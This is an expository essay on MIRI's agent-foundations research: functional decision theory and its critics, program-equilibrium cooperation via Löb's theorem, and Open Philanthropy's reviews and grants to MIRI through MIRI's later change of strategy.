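FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P contains the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and V is the utility of the outcome. The "do" operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and updates only the variables that depend on it. That variable is the physical act in CDT and the output of the agent's current calculation in FDT. The agent can have a variable for this output without knowing the output beforehand. "Argmax" selects the act with the highest expected value.

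FDT agents also treat observations differently, which leads to some strange advice. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing B full. An FDT agent that sees the million asks what its procedure should output in response to a full box B. If the output is "one box", the agent has a 99 percent chance of getting $1,000,000 and otherwise finds box B empty and takes the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", the average is $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see that taking it would not reduce the million. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes, so they almost never find box B full.

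The theory's main forerunners are Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's updateless decision theory. The 2017 formula selects a single act, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a complete policy, as the updateless agents in the 2025 tiling results do. MIRI first presented FDT in March 2017, in a paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. *The Journal of Philosophy* published a version of the paper as Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

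### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An FDT agent cooperates with a psychological twin, because the same decision procedure produces both choices. Yudkowsky had already worked on a related setting with five coauthors. Their paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), covers the case where the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code, and so can reason about each other exactly.

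Earlier researchers had found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding even a comment to one copy's code makes them defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If those axioms prove only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot. It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since mutual defection also looks consistent. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does:

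1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. Arithmetic proves the statement in step 2, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stopped the tiling agents from trusting their successors, here lets two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, which holds even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain more by defecting. The paper's PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

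The original proofs put no limit on how long a program can search for a proof, although Barasz and colleagues note that a large enough limit also works. They also found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to show how programs can sustain cooperation. The cooperation result supports the idea that agents can coordinate without influencing each other, but it does not settle what an agent should do when it has to predict a human or cannot read its opponent's code.

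### The case for FDT and the gap in it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. One of their three arguments is that CDT and EDT agents would commit to doing so if someone warned them in advance. If the commitment is rational, they argue, so is acting as though one had made it, and an FDT agent does this without spending resources on a commitment. Another is that free information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. But an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the contents of box B would lead it to take both boxes.

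Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the argument that FDT agents end up with more utility. Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that one could equally invent a problem that rewards people for choosing options by alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's problem is fair, in much the same sense as in the tiling results, because the predictor's action depends only on what the agent will choose. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

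However, they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on behavior, but that agent can never escape it.

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future problems, which is a further reason to doubt CDT. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent facing fair problems has no incentive to abandon FDT. Yudkowsky sought this kind of stability in the tiling work.

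FDT requires an agent to consider what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. A function has the same output for a given input in every possible world, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula assumes that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on its procedure. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from data, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

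The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, thinks the problem goes deeper. In his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, he notes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. It is also unclear whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem should keep its outputs for all other problems the same. Schwarz asks why the agent cannot instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary possibility.

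Kocurek, who accepts CDT, develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Most people do not know what procedure they follow, so "my procedure" can refer to different functions in different possible worlds. They can therefore apply the theory without supposing anything impossible, and it still gives its usual answers. The difficulty remains for an agent that is certain of its procedure, such as an AI that can read its own source code. Kocurek argues that such an agent can treat an impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean, which keeps its probabilities coherent. But it is still unclear which changes of meaning are reasonable, so this account only partly solves the problem.

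### Blackmail, Procreation and Bomb

Other objections concern the choices FDT recommends. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. An FDT agent may refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid that. But Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

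The calculation in the 2017 paper shows that the advice is less extreme than it sounds. In its example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If there is a 0.09 percent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, while someone known to pay always loses $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1 percent, an FDT agent pays. By the same arithmetic, it would refuse to pay $1 to avert $1,000,000 of damage only if the blackmailer made this mistake less than once in a million cases.

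In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if he is miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born, so if he follows FDT he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and lives better. A commenter replied that the case leads to an endless regress of fathers, and that FDT still makes it less likely that the man never exists. Schwarz answered that the father's choice was only probably the same, and that he saw no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better here.

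Schwarz also argues that an engineer could get many of FDT's benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. For example, a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse blackmail, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate with it.

The best-known counterexample is Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person's choice and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right.

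An FDT agent takes Left and burns, because if its procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. MacAskill objects that when an agent is certain of each act's outcome, the right act is the one with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that hold before anyone sees the boxes. By that standard, an agent who always takes Left burns to death in one case in a trillion trillion and otherwise loses nothing, while an agent who always takes Right almost always pays $100. Left is then the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski added that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that one should judge agents by how they do across everything that could have happened. Another commenter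 noted that if the simulated person saw no bomb, a real person who sees one knows that the predictor erred, and an updateless agent would then take Right as well.

Demski's reply shows why someone might want to be the kind of person who takes Left, but it is less helpful to the person looking at the bomb, who knows that the rare error has happened. MacAskill thinks CDT can judge both acts and characters, so defecting may be the right act even if it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) reaches the same practical advice as FDT, but treats following it as cooperation with one's past self.

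### When two systems run the same procedure

MacAskill also doubts that predictors usually run anything like the agent's procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction is then merely correlated with the agent's choice, so the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill finds this odd, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

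Levinstein and Soares accept this result for a predictor who looks only at eye color, even if 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. This seems right, because someone who resolved to take one box would still have blue eyes. But Levinstein and Soares do not require the predictor to run a copy of the agent's decision procedure. If Death consults an appointment book that reliably lists where people will be, each person's entry depends on their decision procedure, no matter how the book became accurate.

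There are many cases between a prediction based on eye color and one based on a full simulation, and MacAskill argues that somewhere between them a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice. He also questions what it means to run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign has the reverse of its usual meaning, and different functions if it has the usual one. According to MacAskill, no physical fact determines which meaning the sign has, so no fact determines whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure.

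Demski answers that other theories also struggle with agents that are computer programs. An EDT agent, for example, runs into trouble if it can prove too much about what it will do. This is a fair point, but it does not provide the criterion FDT needs for deciding when two systems match.

### FDT in academic philosophy

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses cases that should be less controversial than Newcomb's problem to try to win over philosophers who disagree about that problem. In one, Death has predicted where a traveler will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. Dying in Damascus or Aleppo is worth 0 and escaping Death is worth 1,000. The traveler can also pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501. Wherever Death is waiting, at least one of the cities is better than Olympus, and a CDT agent that chooses between them at random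 expects to do better than by climbing. It therefore stays in a city and dies with nothing. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever it goes, so it climbs and gains 500.

An EDT agent also climbs, but Levinstein and Soares argue that it does so for the wrong reason, since the same reasoning makes it pay in XOR blackmail. They acknowledge that FDT "will remain underspecified" without an account of impossible suppositions and of similarity between procedures.

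Schwarz recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares revise and resubmit their paper, but the journal rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions. Schwarz attributes the rejection mainly to a lack of clarity and accuracy, and also complains that the paper left out similar proposals such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. He sees no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

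Philosophers still discuss the theory, but few, if any, accept it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) cites it as an alternative that agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile blog post, claims that no academic decision theorists accept it, not even Levinstein.

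## How the program was judged, by Open Philanthropy and by MIRI itself

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much money to give MIRI and had to judge whether the institute's research would make AI safer. It found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, partly because much of it fits no established academic field, so it set up an extensive review.

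### What the reviewers read

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* is about software that reasons about its own proofs. The other four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims. They were Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, the completed papers *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and the then-unpublished work on logical induction.

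Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two outside reviewers read each paper on logical uncertainty, but only one read Fallenstein and Kumar's, because few people had the right background. Logical induction had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential at the time. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, and each wrote a review. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The process ended with a day-long meeting of staff and advisors.

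None of the four papers lists Yudkowsky as an author. The funder had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, so that it could judge what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. The tiling and corrigibility papers were not among the five results, and the paper on functional decision theory did not exist yet. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the closest to Yudkowsky's own work, because it implements a version of parametric polymorphism, one of the two main devices in the tiling draft.

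### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It held the second judgment tentatively, because some advisors thought versions of the research could be valuable if pursued effectively. But the advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

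Reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. Its method lets a self-updating program check any chosen number of successive versions of itself, though a larger number requires stronger axioms. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, but noted that nobody had tried the method on a real self-updating program.

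The two advisors who read the paper were less sure that it mattered. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than most safety research because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics and only occasionally by proof. The other rated it about as promising as other proposals, and thought that an AI reasoning from the kinds of evidence people use to judge their own reliability would probably not have the problem.

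This criticism applies equally to the tiling draft, and MIRI conceded much of it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into the same trouble. Soares again defended logic as the best available tool for reasoning about programs, and said MIRI was not aiming to build an AI out of theorem provers.

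### What MIRI predicted

Before sending out the papers, the funder asked MIRI to forecast the reviews. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One outside reviewer was unexcited by the problem, and the other was not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought the paper added very little |
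| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed opinions |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outside reviewer was impressed |

Soares was right to expect a lukewarm response overall, but gave the best-received paper only a 10 percent chance of a good review. Soares had also expected to be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer wrote that the paper's proofs did not establish the result because of flaws that could probably be fixed. Soares accepted that the main proof was "a bit lax", and a co-author, Jessica Taylor, posted clarifications.

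MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky gave some of the reasons in an email that Soares published with the comments. He argued that progress in AI safety mostly means clearer concepts. For example, Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but it moved people from joking about the danger of holding an AI's off switch to seeing an open problem. Yudkowsky expected the eventual solutions to have simple cores about three paragraphs long, which would look obvious to any reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. He considered a difficult proof a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around".

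If Yudkowsky is right, the difficulty of a proof is a poor measure of progress, and unimpressed reviewers would be weak evidence against MIRI. Their reaction would not be evidence for MIRI either, because researchers who were making no progress could give the same warning. His argument also does not address the advisors' doubts about relevance, which had little to do with how hard the proofs were.

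Soares attributed most of that disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It also pointed out that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, which reviewers had considered unimportant, had led directly to logical induction.

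### Why the funder gave $500,000

Because of the review, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for still recommending a grant. It was unsure of its own assessment, since few people were clearly qualified to make one, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research turned out to be valuable, other funders would probably have neglected it. The grant might also bring more people and a wider range of approaches into the field.

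Open Philanthropy's other reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

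### Dewey's essay and the larger grants

In mid-2017 Dewey published a more detailed personal assessment, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). Highly reliable agent design is MIRI's name for research that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, including work on decision theory and on how an agent can trust its successors. Dewey accepted much of the case for it. He agreed that developers without a good account of how an AI should reason will probably make mistakes, and that in a very powerful system some mistakes would be catastrophic.

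However, Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to design or repair a real AI system, and found few strong advocates of the approach among AI researchers. Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the approach would significantly help people build safe AI if there was little other safety research, and about a 10 percent chance after allowing for the alternatives. Dewey considered the most promising alternative to be training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

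Dewey was more positive about other parts of Yudkowsky's work. Dewey counted corrigibility as a separate topic, which had drawn much more interest from AI researchers and had consistently seemed more promising to the advisors. Dewey also thought MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mostly on the word of a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. Dewey blamed its lack of support among other philosophers on social dynamics and poor communication, but did not think these could explain the lack of interest among AI researchers.

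Soares replied that the mistakes MIRI worried about were early design choices that look small. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. Soares did not think an advanced AI's code had to be proven safe. He expected most flawed designs to fail to work, or to be misaligned in ways developers could easily see.

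Another commenter suspected that Christiano's work on learning from people looked better than MIRI's only because it had received less criticism. Christiano answered that his work was also more concrete, and therefore easier to criticize. The same commenter objected that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. The concern is reasonable, but someone else pointed out that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside the institute.

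In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, who did not include Yudkowsky, had produced that result. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. It remained skeptical of the research on balance, but saw a more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

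In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it saw the pros and cons much as before and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. The growth in funding is therefore weak evidence that reviewers had come to rate the agenda as a whole more highly.

### The research MIRI kept private

By then much of MIRI's effort had moved to research that outsiders could not review. In November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described new research directions based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Agent foundations continued alongside them. The new work involved writing software to test ideas, and one aim was to find a transparent alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error.

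MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares believed that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about that risk. He acknowledged that donors would find it harder to judge the work.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had "largely failed". Soares, quoted in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also said the work had been moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

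This verdict applied to the research that began in 2017, not to the papers on tiling, corrigibility or decision theory. MIRI was still publishing work on agent foundations, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to model the boundary between an agent and its environment. But the failure has some bearing on the older program, because in 2018 Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and warned that anyone who wasn't excited by functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

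In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). It closed the agent foundations team that summer, according to Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Demski, Garrabrant and others left to continue their research independently.

### The deep-learning condition in 2026

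The advisors' 20-year period runs until 2036. Halfway through it, the leading AI systems are all products of deep learning and are far more capable than anything that existed in 2016, so the advisors' condition looks much more likely to be met than it did then. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed even some people at MIRI more than they had expected, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter*.

This also weakens one of Soares's replies to the reviewers. Basic research has not changed which kind of advanced AI people are building, and MIRI's attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent failed. Soares had accepted in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, MIRI's ideas would mostly have to help by applying directly to deep-learning systems.

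People still disagree about whether they do. In a discussion of *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor whose proof underlies the FairBot cooperation result saw little connection between agent foundations and the AIs companies are now developing, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough to have a theory like those of physics. A defender replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Someone else added that only MIRI and a few academics have come close to looking for such a theory, while a great deal of effort has gone into improving deep learning.
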